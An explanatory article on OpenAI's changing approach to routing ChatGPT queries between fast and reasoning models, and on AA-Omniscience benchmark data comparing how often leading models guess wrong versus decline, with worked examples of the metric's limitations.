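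On December 11, OpenAI announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" for people on the Free and $5-a-month Go plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest version to run, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

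The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a news summary. But it had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, apparently because users disliked waiting. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

Neither figure measures errors, so the rollback doesn't show that the router was bad at finding questions that needed reasoning. It may have found them and still lost users. The benefit rule counts the wait against escalating. If reasoning would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90%, but a user would give up 15 points of accuracy to avoid the delay, the fast answer is better for that user. OpenAI's computing costs are another reason to prefer the fast answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning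 old habits* argues that OpenAI should instead have taught people that a slower answer is often a better one. That may be right for a medical question, but it's less persuasive for a request to reword an email.

### Automatic and manual choice in late 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI moved automatic switching for paying users from the main menu to the settings, as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking". The menu then offered Instant, Thinking and Pro, depending on the plan. The option was already on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto, according to a copy of OpenAI's announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

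Manual choice became more detailed over the following months. In October, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for professional tasks, offered presets combining a model with an effort level, such as GPT-6.1 Sol at Light or GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium, according to the *ChatGPT release notes*. *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) advises developers to match the model to the workload and tune the reasoning effort. The GPT-5 system card had included a plan to merge the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future", but in November 2026 OpenAI was still offering two new models side by side, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

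Escalation also continued in other products. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's voice mode has been able since September 2026 to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or reason about a harder question, though users choose the model and effort. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, pick a model for each task automatically and can use several on the same job, as Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone isn't waiting for each reply, so the delay that hurt the GPT-5 router may matter less there.

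Independent measurements of such systems are rare. GitHub's Copilot Fusion divides coding work between OpenAI and Anthropic models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that Fusion scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding index, at half the cost per task. Opus 5.5 scored 62 running in Anthropic's own coding software, while Fusion ran in different software. The comparison also did not include a version that divides the work at random, so the saving may come from using cheaper models rather than from choosing well between them.

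Companies also replace models faster than anyone could finish a careful study of a router. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to a headline in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of its cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A threshold for escalating from Sol to Astra that was sensible in September could have been badly wrong two months later.

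### How often leading models guess

There is better public data on whether models decline questions they can't answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

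The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort. "Guessing" is a convenient name for this, though some of the wrong answers are probably false beliefs that the model would repeat every time.

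A low rate can come from good discrimination, where the model declines mainly the questions it would get wrong, or from declining many questions overall. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Declines half at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 |
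| Declines mostly its errors | 58 | 12 | 30 | 29% | 46 |

Declining at random requires no self-knowledge, yet it cuts the guess rate from 100% to 29%. The selective model has the same guess rate but withholds only two right answers, compared with 30 for random declining. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two because it ignores withheld right answers.

A very small model can answer few of the questions correctly, but it can still score well on this measure by declining nearly all of them. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the test in September 2026, at 1%.

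The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it does penalize a model for withholding right answers. The next table shows four leading models but omits GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

 Some entries are calculated from the firm's rounded results, so they are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Guess rate | Net score |
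|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it has the best net score because it has few questions left to guess on. Argon has the lowest guessing rate of the four and the lowest net score.

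The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as a right answer did good, Carbon would score higher than Fable 5.2. Carbon would also leave fewer errors in a system that passed every declined question to a search tool or a person. About 7% of its complete answers are wrong, compared with 13% for Fable 5.2, but it would pass on roughly four times as many questions.

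A model's guess rate can rise because the model has improved. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% in October, nine points below that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 20/40, or 50%. If a new version correctly answers six of the declined questions and still gets 20 wrong, the rate rises to 20/34, or 59%. Whether this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra depends on which questions it newly got right.

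A model's rate can also change because the test has changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%, but Argon's fell from 15% to 4%, so rates from before and after the change aren't comparable.

The amount of reasoning can also matter. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. But Fable 5.2's rate, inferred from its published scores, stayed between 57% and 59% at its three highest effort levels, while its accuracy rose from 77% to 79%.
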